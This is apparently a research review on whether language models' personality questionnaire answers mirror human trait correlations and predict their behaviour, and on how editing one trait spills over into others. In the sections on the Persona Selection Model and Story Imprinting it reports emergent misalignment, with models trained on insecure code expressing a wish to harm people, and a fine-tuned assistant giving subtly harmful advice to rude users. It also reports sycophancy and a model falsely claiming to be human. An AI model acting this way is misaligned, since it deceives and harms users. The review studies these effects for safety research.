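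One result from newer models looks better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used four models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, to stand in for individual people. For all four, a network analysis, which groups items whose answers are related, placed ten items from the Big Five Inventory in five groups matching the five traits, with replication rates above .99. Four of the ten items are reverse-keyed, and each was grouped with its own trait. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024, the reverse-keyed items had grouped together instead. This is progress on the artifact that spoiled the earlier persona experiments. The test is fairly easy, though, because some of the pairs are near-opposites, and the grouping of items doesn't show how strongly the groups correlate.

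For models that answer as themselves, size matters less. Among Meyer and colleagues' 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the strength of the answering habit correlated with the logarithm of size at between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was significant, but with 46 models the interval around −.25 runs from about −.50 to .04, so a moderate decline is possible. The ten proprietary models had a weaker habit (.23 on average, against .48 for open models and .09 for the average person). Even so, leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles when scored only on the ordinary items or only on the reverse-keyed ones. A weaker habit also removes only one obstacle to a human-like structure and doesn't guarantee that the model has one.

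*LLMs and Personalities* found that larger models gave more consistent answers under most personas, but the trend varied a lot by trait and persona, and shuffling the questions still changed the results. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters and found that the measurements remained unstable across that range.

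All differences between the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested together account for 3% of the variance in scores, so the effect of size on average scores can't account for more than that. Size could still change how traits correlate, but the four traits that merged did so across a pool of 49 families, which is hard to explain if human-like structure is the norm among them.

### What model families do to the statistics

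Because models of one family are not independent respondents, a pool carries less information than its size suggests. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If $N$ models come in families of $m$ on average, and models in the same family correlate at $\rho$, the pool carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. The figure of 82 for Zierahn and colleagues' pool comes from this formula with a $\rho$ of .5. With a $\rho$ of .9 it falls to 53, barely more than the number of families. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because they are separately trained systems. That is true, but it doesn't make them unrelated.

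$\rho$ depends on what the researcher measures. On the main component in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, GPT-5.4 scores 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. Because models from the same developer differ so much on this component, treating them as independent may be less of a mistake here than it is elsewhere. The "Pro" model scores lower in both pairs, and the highest score belongs to a small model, Command R7B, but this is weak evidence of a size trend because there are only two pairs and the variants may differ in much besides size. A low score also means that a model's answers report less inner experience and are more desirable, which has no obvious connection to having human trait correlations.

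Larger models also tend to be newer. Suppose an older family comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and scores .50 on some measure of human-likeness at every size, while a newer family comes in sizes of 70, 120 and 400 billion and always scores .80. Size has no effect within either family, but across the six models the score correlates with the logarithm of size at .86. Newer families have better data and different post-training, and either could explain the higher scores. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on which much of the persona literature relies, has this problem.

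Comparisons within a family avoid that problem, so the Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat results are the best evidence for a size effect. If size had no effect, the scores of three models would rise with size by chance one time in six, and this would happen in both families one time in 36. The pattern suggests a size effect, but these models are old, and Llama 2-Chat 70B and 13B both scored .82 on convergent validity.

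### Following a persona better without being more human

Larger models could also do better simply because they are better at playing the character in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms behind instruction-following and language understanding help models emulate personality. Their second experiment fits this explanation. They described the character with trait adjectives at nine strengths, up to "extremely", and measured how far the median score moved between the lowest and the highest. The score moved 3.67 points out of a possible 4 for Flan-PaLM 540B, but only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

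Following persona instructions well can make a model's trait correlations *less* human. A model that follows them perfectly changes only the traits it is told to change. For example, when prompts changed the other four traits of a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, its median openness score stayed near 3. If a researcher assigns high and low levels of each trait independently, a model that follows the instructions perfectly will have trait correlations of zero, while a less accurate one may also change traits it wasn't told to change, making them correlate. So a model can score better on persona tests without having more human correlations, depending on how much the personas specify.

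The base models may have failed because they did not treat the prompt, "respond in a way that matches this description", as an instruction. If the 50 profiles hardly affect a model's answers, there is too little variation to correlate, whatever the model has learned about people. Suh and colleagues' work with stories shows that a base model can learn a good deal about people, since the base version of Llama 3.1 70B inferred authors' traits better than the assistant version did. Instruction tuning probably makes such knowledge easier to elicit with a questionnaire, without necessarily creating it.

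### Post-training and human behavior

In the largest comparison of base and tuned models, the base models matched human behavior more closely. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, a dataset they call Psych-201. In one experiment, people decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. A model reads the transcript up to each decision, and the researchers record the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If that probability is .8, the model's error is $-\ln .8 = .22$; if it is .4, the error is .92. A lower average error means a closer match.

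Tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did worse than their base versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small, at $d = 0.11$ for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The tuned models' most likely answer also matched people's less often than before, so the decline isn't merely a result of tuned models being more certain of their answers while people's answers vary.

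The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models in predicting people has grown with each generation, from $d = 0.02$ in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. A newer base model can therefore predict people better than its predecessor and still lose more of that ability in post-training. But the effect of post-training depends on what the developer trains for. Fine-tuning Centaur on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset improved its predictions of people, even on tasks it had not seen ($d = 0.28$).

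Binz and colleagues also gave the models information about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and, where available, questionnaire answers. This hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions ($d$ between −0.02 and 0.02). Wang and colleagues got much better results with interview transcripts, but they predicted Big Five scores, whereas Binz and colleagues predicted responses such as whether someone takes "bunkpunk" for a word, which presumably have little to do with personality.

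None of this measures trait correlations. A tuned model could predict single decisions slightly worse and still match the human correlation between kindness and diligence. Plisiecki and colleagues cite Binz and colleagues' finding to support their own hypothesis that post-training produces the main component in their 50 models. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the finding would be just as likely if the component had another source. The shift towards desirable traits that Zierahn and colleagues found in tuned models is closer to the question, but it doesn't favor post-training as a source of human-like structure either.

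### Claims about size that hold up

Within a family of instruction-tuned models, larger ones are better at portraying people, in that they answer more consistently when playing a person and keep the five traits further apart. This is well supported for models up to about 2024. The recent digital-twin result suggests that current models have mostly stopped sorting items by the direction of their wording.

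There is very little evidence for the stronger claim that larger models' own traits correlate more as people's do. The answering habit declines only weakly with size among open models, and the proprietary models that do better differ from the rest in too many ways to attribute their results to size. Tuned models are more human on persona questionnaires but not in predicting what people do in experiments, so any claim that tuning makes models more human should name the measure.

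A cleaner test is feasible with open models. Researchers could take one model family in several sizes, with the base and tuned version of each, and give every model the same few hundred detailed personas in a format that base models can continue. They could then compare each model's trait correlations with the human ones. To study the models' own traits, they would need to replace the personas with copies of each model trained to differ from one another.

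## When questionnaire answers track behaviour and when they do not

A developer who uses human data to guess the side effects of making a model kinder wants to know how the model will behave, and questionnaire answers can fail to show this in two ways. The model's kindness score may be unrelated to how kindly it treats users. Or each trait score may predict the matching behaviour fairly well, but two scores, such as kindness and diligence, may be correlated when kind and diligent behaviour are not.

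### Predicting a behaviour and predicting a correlation

An invented example has two pools of four models. Each model's kindness score equals its diligence score, so the two traits correlate at 1. The researchers also record how often each model comforts an upset user and how often it double-checks a sum.

| | Kindness and diligence scores | Pool 1: comforts | Pool 1: double-checks | Pool 2: comforts | Pool 2: double-checks |
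|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Model B | 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Model C | 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Model D | 4 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

In pool 1, the scores are uncorrelated with the behaviours, so they cannot help anyone pick a kind model. Yet the two behaviours correlate with each other at 1, just as the two traits do. In pool 2, each score correlates with its own behaviour at .71, but the two behaviours are uncorrelated.

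Suppose two trait scores correlate at $r_t$ and each correlates with its own behaviour at $p$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the parts of the two behaviours that the scores don't explain. If those parts are unrelated to both scores, the behaviours correlate at

$$r_b = p^2\, r_t + (1-p^2)\,\rho$$

Pool 1 has $p = 0$ and $\rho = 1$, and pool 2 has $p^2 = .5$ and $\rho = -1$.

In people, too, the correlation $p$ between questionnaire answers and behaviour is not large. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about .20. Stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate more strongly with doing it, at about .47 in a 2001 meta-analysis. With $p = .20$, the human correlation of .43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness adds only .02 to the correlation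 between one agreeable act and one conscientious act. With $p = .47$, it adds .09.

Broad traits predict average behaviour better than they predict single acts. If single kind acts correlate with the kindness score at .20 and with one another at .10, the average of 20 such acts correlates with the score at about .53. A model's questionnaire score that fails to predict its behaviour on one task may therefore be no worse a predictor than a person's.

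### Broad traits and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion* tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from small Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4o. They filled in the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, and then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
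- In an association test, it matched names typical of two social groups with good and bad words.
- It answered factual questions and rated its confidence before and after reviewing its answers. This gave one score for accurate confidence and one for consistent confidence.
- It answered moral dilemmas, then saw a user disagree, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides (sycophancy).

For most pairs of trait and task, human studies suggest which direction the association should take. Agreeable people, for example, should give in more often. About 24% of the associations in the models were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance, so the models' questionnaire answers and behaviour may be related. But only 52% of the significant associations went in the direction found in humans, which is about what guessing would achieve.

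Larger models did somewhat better. The share of associations in the human direction was 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the last was clearly above 50%. If all 12 models were at chance, at least one would do that well about a quarter of the time.

The test is also narrow, because the researchers fitted a separate regression for each model and task, using 27 runs that differed in prompt and temperature and by chance. It shows whether a model gives in more under settings where it describes itself as more agreeable, not whether agreeable models give in more than disagreeable ones. Pooling the models gave similarly mixed results.

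The questionnaire scores correlated much as they do in people. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness reliably correlated with self-regulation. These human-like correlations appeared even though the models' answers were a poor guide to their behaviour.

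Telling a model to play an agreeable character strongly raised its agreeableness score but barely changed its sycophancy. A prompt for high self-regulation was associated with lower agreeableness and openness, although those traits had risen together across runs without such prompts. This reversal is less certain than it looks because all six traits were in one regression. A negative weight means agreeableness was low given the other five scores, so the score itself may not have fallen.

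### The same statement as a claim and as advice

The mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour might come from comparing unrelated things, since a Big Five item has little in common with a card game. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) based the behavioural test on the questionnaire items themselves. They collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could apply to an adviser. For example, they turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to do this.

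A language model then turned each statement into 16 dilemmas, each with one option that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 remained. Ten other people chose the options they preferred.

Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements and answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, with an instruction to commit to one option. To compare ratings with advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed on an option, because on the others a model might just pick the obviously right answer.

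All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. A model's rank on the ratings often did not predict its rank on the advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with one statement than another also predicted the advice inconsistently, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

The impulsiveness result is the weakest of these, because there is no reason for the middle of a rating scale to correspond to 50% of a set of dilemmas. A cautious adviser could reasonably recommend the quick option in most of the dilemmas if their details supported it. The mismatch in ranks is more serious, but the models gave such similar advice that a questionnaire could do little to rank them. Even when people split evenly, the average model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, and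 ten models from different series agreed with one another at least 83% of the time.

### What happens when the model has just read the questionnaire

Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the earlier result depended on measuring broad traits and on using separate conversations for the questionnaire and the task. They compared the Big Five with items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which covers a person's attitude to an action, the social pressure to do it, their control over it and their intention to do it. These items name the action and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

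The experiment used 11 models and four tasks similar to the earlier ones. For each task, the items were about one of two policies, such as following one's own judgement or deferring when uncertain. Each model answered under 27 settings per policy, and the researchers scored how well its behaviour fitted the policy. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behaviour for the item type that best predicted behaviour in the same conversation.

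| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

On the first three tasks, the best Big Five trait correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07, even when both were measured in the same conversation. Of 88 correlations between traits and tasks within individual models, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The specific items had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour on these three tasks, within the range found between people's intentions and their behaviour. But when the items and tasks were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

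The questionnaire itself reduced sycophancy. After reading items about independent judgement, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the other person's opinion. Without the questionnaire in the conversation, they gave in 75% to 100% of the time. The items apparently worked as an instruction, so a safety test that asks about sycophancy and then measures it in the same conversation could make a model look much more independent than it is.

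Oddly, the negative correlation for implicit bias suggests that models with a stronger intention to avoid bias make more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice backfire. The scoring method could also explain it. Most models made strongly stereotyped associations in every set-up, which fits the policy of answering quickly and intuitively but violates the policy of avoiding bias. If a model endorses avoiding bias more strongly than answering intuitively, as most assistants would, its endorsement and its policy score will correlate negatively even if its behaviour never varies. When the researchers compared matched runs under the two policies using the raw bias score, only a weak correlation of .16 remained.

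The same check raised the card-game correlation in the same conversation to .46 and lowered the sycophancy correlation to −.02. It doesn't work for honesty, because the two honesty policies (reporting accurate confidence and keeping confidence stable) aren't opposites. The scoring may therefore explain part of the honesty result too, and Kocielnik and colleagues call honesty a provisional case.

Giving the models 30 different personas made their self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next. It didn't restore the link to behaviour in any model that had lost it, and the honesty correlation in separate conversations fell from .53 to .38.

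The self-reports also correlated with one another much as people's do. Attitude correlated with intention at roughly .6 to .8 (.49 in people), control at about .5 (.43) and social pressure at about .3 (.34). These values hardly changed when the questionnaire and the task were given in separate conversations, although for sycophancy the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared.

### Replies to everyday questions

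*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines behaviour closer to everyday chatbot use. It uses 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice columns, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in short questionnaires on the Big Five and on human values. A reply counts as agreeable if people's agreeableness scores correlated at least .30 with their similarity ratings for that reply.

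Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each reply, and averaged the log-probabilities for each trait and value. They then compared each model's ranking of traits and values with the ranking from its questionnaire answers. Rankings from two questionnaires on the same traits or values agreed well, with an average rank correlation of .77 for the Big Five and .74 for values. Rankings from the replies correlated with those from the questionnaires at only .11 to .31.

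They also measured how far the scores of single items depend on which trait or value the item belongs to. The measure, η², is the share of the variance between items that these groups explain. Even random groups explain some of it, so each value needs its own baseline:

| | η² | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Models, Big Five questionnaire | .492 | .093 |
| Models, Big Five questionnaire with disguised items | .241 | .093 |
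| Models, values questionnaire | .526 | .231 |
| Models, values questionnaire with disguised items | .432 | .231 |
| Models, probability of value-related replies | .038 | .040 |
| People, ratings of the same replies | .084 | .023 |

Song and colleagues rewrote the items to disguise the trait. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the disguised items, about half of the consistency on the Big Five questionnaire disappeared, so much of it probably came from the models recognising trait words. Instruction tuning strengthened this reliance on trait words on the values questionnaire, where it raised η² from .417 to .613 with the original items but left it at about .45 with the disguised ones.

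The fall from about .5 to chance in the replies overstates the difference. A reply's probability depends heavily on its length and phrasing, so traits would explain only a small share of it even in a model with strong dispositions. People's ratings reached only .084 on the same replies, but that was clearly above chance, unlike the models' probabilities. Agreement in rank order remained poor when the researchers corrected for length.

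Demographic personas showed the same split. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as an older or a left-wing person, for example, answers to the 40-item values questionnaire shifted much as those groups differ in a large European survey (average cosine similarity .60). The probabilities of the models' replies shifted in directions unrelated to the survey differences (−.03). A model may therefore know how a group fills in a questionnaire without writing replies that fit that group, which limits what the persona experiments can show.

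### What makes a self-report informative

Specific items help, as they do in people, but they aren't enough. Taubenfeld and colleagues based their dilemmas on the same statements the models had rated, and the ratings still predicted poorly. One difference is that the card-game items named the exact task, whereas a general rule such as "think before acting" doesn't specify how much it should count against a bargain that expires in five minutes. Writing items for models instead of people doesn't guarantee success either. Contreras gave models a questionnaire made for them and found, as the title *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* reports, that it didn't predict what they do.

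For questionnaire answers to track behaviour, the behaviour must also be repeatable. Sycophancy correlated at −.02 between the two set-ups, so no questionnaire could have predicted it in both. In the card game, the correlation between set-ups was .41 for behaviour and .23 for self-reports. If these are treated as reliabilities, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour could hardly exceed $\sqrt{.41 \times .23}$, or .31, even if the self-reports were otherwise accurate. The .12 found in separate conversations is low, but less so against a maximum of .31 than against a maximum of 1.

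Giving the questionnaire and the behavioural test in the same conversation is reasonable if the application will also keep the questions in the prompt. Otherwise, the result partly measures how the questionnaire itself affects the model's behaviour.

Broad traits may still predict some differences between models. Among the 11 models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as expected in people (standardised weight .63). But models higher in openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what is expected in people. Neither result is reliable enough to use, because they come from eight such tests on only 11 models.

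Big Five scores predict behaviour better in people than in models, though the human correlations are also low. The 54 observations from a single model would usually have been too few to detect a correlation of .20, but the pooled data from all 11 models would very probably have been enough. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the human correlations come from differences between people, while the model correlations come from one model answering under different settings.

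### Whether trait correlations carry over to behaviour

None of these four studies tests whether two behaviours correlate as the matching traits do. Each relates scores to behaviour, or one set of self-reports to another. Song and colleagues come closest by asking whether replies that express the same value go together, but they compare replies within one model. For example, agreeable reply A might be likely and agreeable reply B unlikely in one model, while both are somewhat more likely in a second. The agreeable replies don't cluster within either model, but their probabilities rise together across the two.

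Taubenfeld and colleagues' design produces a self-report score and an advice score for four traits in each of 25 models, which is most of the data needed to test whether the traits correlate the same way in self-reports as in advice. Someone could correlate the four self-report scores across models, do the same for the four advice scores, and compare the two tables. The estimates would be rough, because with 25 independent models, a correlation of .43 has a 95% confidence interval from about .04 to .71. The models' advice is also so similar that small changes in the dilemmas could change the correlations between advice scores a lot.

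A better experiment would work as follows:

1. Take respondents that really differ, such as copies of one model trained to be more or less kind, diligent or anxious, and give them no persona.
2. Give each respondent a questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, half of them disguised.
3. In separate conversations, give each respondent about 20 tasks per trait, and have raters who haven't seen the questionnaire scores judge the behaviour.
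4. Compute the correlations between traits, between behaviours, and between each trait and each behaviour, and compare all three tables with those of people who did the same tasks.

The number of tasks matters as much as the number of respondents. Suppose kind and diligent behaviour truly correlate at .43, but two tasks that measure the same trait correlate at only .10. With one task per trait, the measured correlation between the two behaviours would be about .04, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 respondents. With 20 tasks per trait, it would be about .30, with an interval from about .11 to .47.

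## What human trait correlations predict about editing one trait

How much training one trait changes another depends on what the training does, as well as on how the traits are correlated. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at .43. If a model's traits are related in the same way, one might expect training that raises its agreeableness by one standard deviation to raise its conscientiousness by .43 standard deviations under some assumptions about the training, but other assumptions give very different numbers from the same human data.

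### Three accounts of an edit

On the selection account, the model has learned about a large population of people and characters, and training makes it portray a different sort of member. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on trait $A$ is, on average, $r$ standard deviations above average on trait $B$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The same ratio holds if training only gives more weight to some characters than others. If it multiplies each character's weight by $e^{kA}$, where $k$ grows with the amount of training, and the traits are normally distributed, the averages shift by

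$$\Delta A = k, \qquad \Delta B = r\,k$$

On the factor account, training moves an unobserved factor that affects both traits. Each trait then changes in proportion to its loading, $\ell$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{\Delta B}{\Delta A} = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_A}$$

An edit could also change only $A$, in which case $B$ would stay the same regardless of how the two traits correlate across the population.

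Take two traits that load .9 and .3 on a shared factor and have nothing else in common. They correlate at .9 × .3 = .27. The accounts then predict:

| | Change in B when A rises by 1 | Change in A when B rises by 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | .27 | .27 | .07 |
| Shared factor | .33 | 3 | 1 |
| One trait alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3 arises because $B$ depends only weakly on the factor. To raise $B$ by 1, training has to raise the factor by 1/.3, or 3.33, which raises $A$ by .9 × 3.33, or 3. Under selection, a character with a high $B$ probably has a factor score only slightly above average, because most of the variation in $B$ comes from other sources.

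### Symmetry as a test

Selection predicts the same spillover from $A$ to $B$ as from $B$ to $A$, which researchers can check by editing each trait in turn. Symmetry would also help developers. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that they could train a model to have a concerning trait and see which harmless traits change with it, to learn which harmless traits might raise the concerning one.

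A symmetric result alone is weak evidence for selection, because isolated edits are also symmetric, and so are factor edits when the two loadings are equal. The size of the spillover also has to match what selection predicts. Even then, a single measurement isn't conclusive, because an edit that moves the shared factor and also changes $A$ directly can give any ratio between 0 and .33 in the example, including .27.

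An asymmetric result can still be consistent with selection. Suppose post-training has already made the model so agreeable that the characters it might portray vary in agreeableness only a third as much as the original population. Raising agreeableness by one original standard deviation would still raise conscientiousness by .43 standard deviations, but raising conscientiousness by one would raise agreeableness by only about .06, because the remaining characters differ little in agreeableness.

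The product of the two ratios is a better test because it doesn't depend on the traits' units of measurement. Under selection it equals the squared correlation within the remaining population (here about .02), and under a pure factor edit it equals 1. Both tests can fail when a trait is already near the end of its scale. If a model almost never refuses harmless requests, no edit to another trait can make it refuse them noticeably less.

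### One Big Five edit under each account

The selection account's predictions for an edit that raises agreeableness by one standard deviation come directly from the human correlations. The factor account's predictions are calculated from loadings, which are estimated by fitting a single factor to the same correlations.

| Change in | Selection | Shared factor | Agreeableness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
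| Conscientiousness | +.43 | +1.10 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | −.36 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Extraversion | +.26 | +1.01 | 0 |
| Openness | +.21 | +.73 | 0 |

Selection and the factor account predict the same direction for every change and the same order of sizes, but the sizes differ. Raising openness by one standard deviation, for example, should raise agreeableness by .21 under selection and by 1.36 if the edit moves the factor. A study that checks only whether larger predicted changes go with larger observed ones can't distinguish the two accounts. It would have to compare the sizes themselves or edit the other traits too.

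The general evaluative factor also predicts the changes in the factor column. Training a model to be kinder would improve its other traits too, and training it to be spiteful would worsen them. Traits may load on this factor differently in models than in humans, since extraversion in particular often doesn't rise when developers train an assistant to be good. If a population's traits all correlate at .92, as four traits did across 244 models, selection predicts nearly the same changes as the factor account, so the size of the spillover can't distinguish the two.

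If the artifact explanation is right, an edit will change questionnaire scores but not behaviour outside the questionnaire. When an edit only makes a model choose higher numbers, a balanced questionnaire will show no change in its traits. An edit that makes the answers more flattering is harder to detect, because the questionnaire profile then looks like the factor column. Detecting it requires measuring behaviour, and those measurements can also mislead when a language model is the judge. If the judge rates warm replies as more diligent, warmth will appear to spill over into diligence even if the edited model checks its work no more often than before.

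### The Persona Selection Model

The main argument for the selection account is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). They hold that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They credit earlier writers with the idea.

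In their account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the model learns to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, it gives more weight to the characters who would have answered that way. In symbols, for a character $c$:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Their leading example is emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Here is how the update could work, with invented numbers:

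| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding a security flaw | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 1% | 21% |
| Careless | 8% | 30% | 56% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 23% |

One known remedy is to have the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which keeps the model from becoming broadly malicious. The formula accounts for this because all three characters would then write the flawed code about equally often, so the weights hardly change. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly relates the spread of a learned behaviour to how the persona that the training context elicits compares with the model's default one.

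Marks and colleagues draw on several other kinds of evidence:

- A model trained to use archaic bird names went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states.
- Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that becomes more active when the model is emergently misaligned. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it strengthens or weakens the misbehaviour.
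- The direction in a model's activations that marks it as an assistant already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.
- Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

The evidence from inside the models is most directly relevant to trait correlations. If post-training reuses what the model learned about characters, the associations it learned between their traits should carry over too. Marks and colleagues add that current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones, which would make the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is.

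### What the model leaves open

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI product does. They describe a range of views and are unsure which is closest to the truth. At one end, the underlying model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the Assistant.

Some observations don't fit the view that the model is a pure simulator. In one experiment, the prompt says in the user's voice that a coin flip will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes. When the model continues the user's text, it writes the outcome that leads to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model gives each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences apparently affect what the model writes even when it is writing as the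 user.

The Persona Selection Model also doesn't imply the figure of .43 unless traits correlate among the language model's characters as they do among people who fill in questionnaires. The characters a language model learns include villains, saints and robots, and writers may exaggerate how often good qualities occur together. A language model could therefore select characters as Marks and colleagues describe and still show spillover that can't be predicted from human trait correlations.

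The training examples must also be evidence about agreeableness alone, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the agreeable answers are also cheerful and talkative, making them equally strong evidence of extraversion. With human correlations, openness then rises by .64 units for every 1.26 that agreeableness rises. The spillover onto openness is .51 per unit of agreeableness instead of .21, although the correlations haven't changed.

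The edit also has to change agreeableness itself beyond the training prompts. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a trait in new domains is often a linear function of its rate in the training domain, once both rates are converted to positions on a normal curve. But this finding concerns one trait across settings, not spillover from one trait to another.

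### Objections to the selection account

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of showing it example answers, may eventually produce something unlike any character in the training text. One commenter in an online forum discussion of *The persona selection model* expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the existing persona gradually instead of switching to another. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make their persona selection model less useful, though they saw no sign of this during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete description of how AI behaves even now. If the objection is right, human correlations should predict the effects of light fine-tuning on example answers better than those of long reinforcement learning.

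*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different difficulty. It reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans, including 100 in which a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, but when a system prompt gave it a dismissive persona, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.

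The paper suggests that this may conflict with the Persona Selection Model, because the stories contain no AI characters and a perfectly harmless assistant would also write them on request. A plausible reading is that the stories changed the population itself. The model learned that helpful people talk about bees, and the Assistant is a helpful person, so it talks about them too. If so, traits do spread through learned associations, but training can also create new associations, and human correlations can predict spillover only as long as the training data don't teach the model different ones.

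The most general objection is that the Persona Selection Model explains results too easily after the fact. Another commenter argues that if training on insecure code had left models harmless, its supporters would have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. One of the post's writers replied that the relevant comparison is with the model before training, and that the flaws in the data do not look accidental. The formula supports the first point, because a character gains weight whenever it is more likely than average to give the trained answer. In the invented example, if malicious characters start at .1% instead of 2%, they still rise to about 1.5%. But the critic is right that the size of the effect depends on base rates nobody has measured, so almost any small increase would fit, though the critic found the bird names result harder to dismiss.

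The critic asks for surprising predictions made in advance. Human trait correlations can supply them, because psychologists published the numbers before anyone edited a language model. If editing one trait changed a model's other traits about as much as these correlations predict, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model selects from a human-like population. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, since the model might be selecting from a population whose traits correlate differently.

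## A test of the prediction on three models and 24 traits

In 2026, Hunter and colleagues used training to raise each of 24 traits, one at a time, in three language models. They measured the changes in the other 23 traits and compared them with a forecast based on human trait correlations. The rank correlation between the forecast and the changes was .32, where 1 would mean that the forecast put the changes in the right order. For each model, the changes that the same training produced in the other two models were a better predictor, with a rank correlation of .71.

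Some of the 24 traits, such as agreeableness, narcissism and spitefulness, come from personality research. Others, such as seeking power, claiming to be sentient and complying with harmful requests, matter mainly for AI safety. Agreeableness and neuroticism are the only Big Five traits among the 24, so the experiment can't test whether raising agreeableness raises conscientiousness by .43.

### Four ways to raise a trait

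Hunter and colleagues used four methods, two that change only the prompt and two that change the model's weights:

- System prompt: instructions at the start of the prompt tell the model to show the trait.
- Examples in the prompt: the model first reads eight questions with answers that show the trait strongly.
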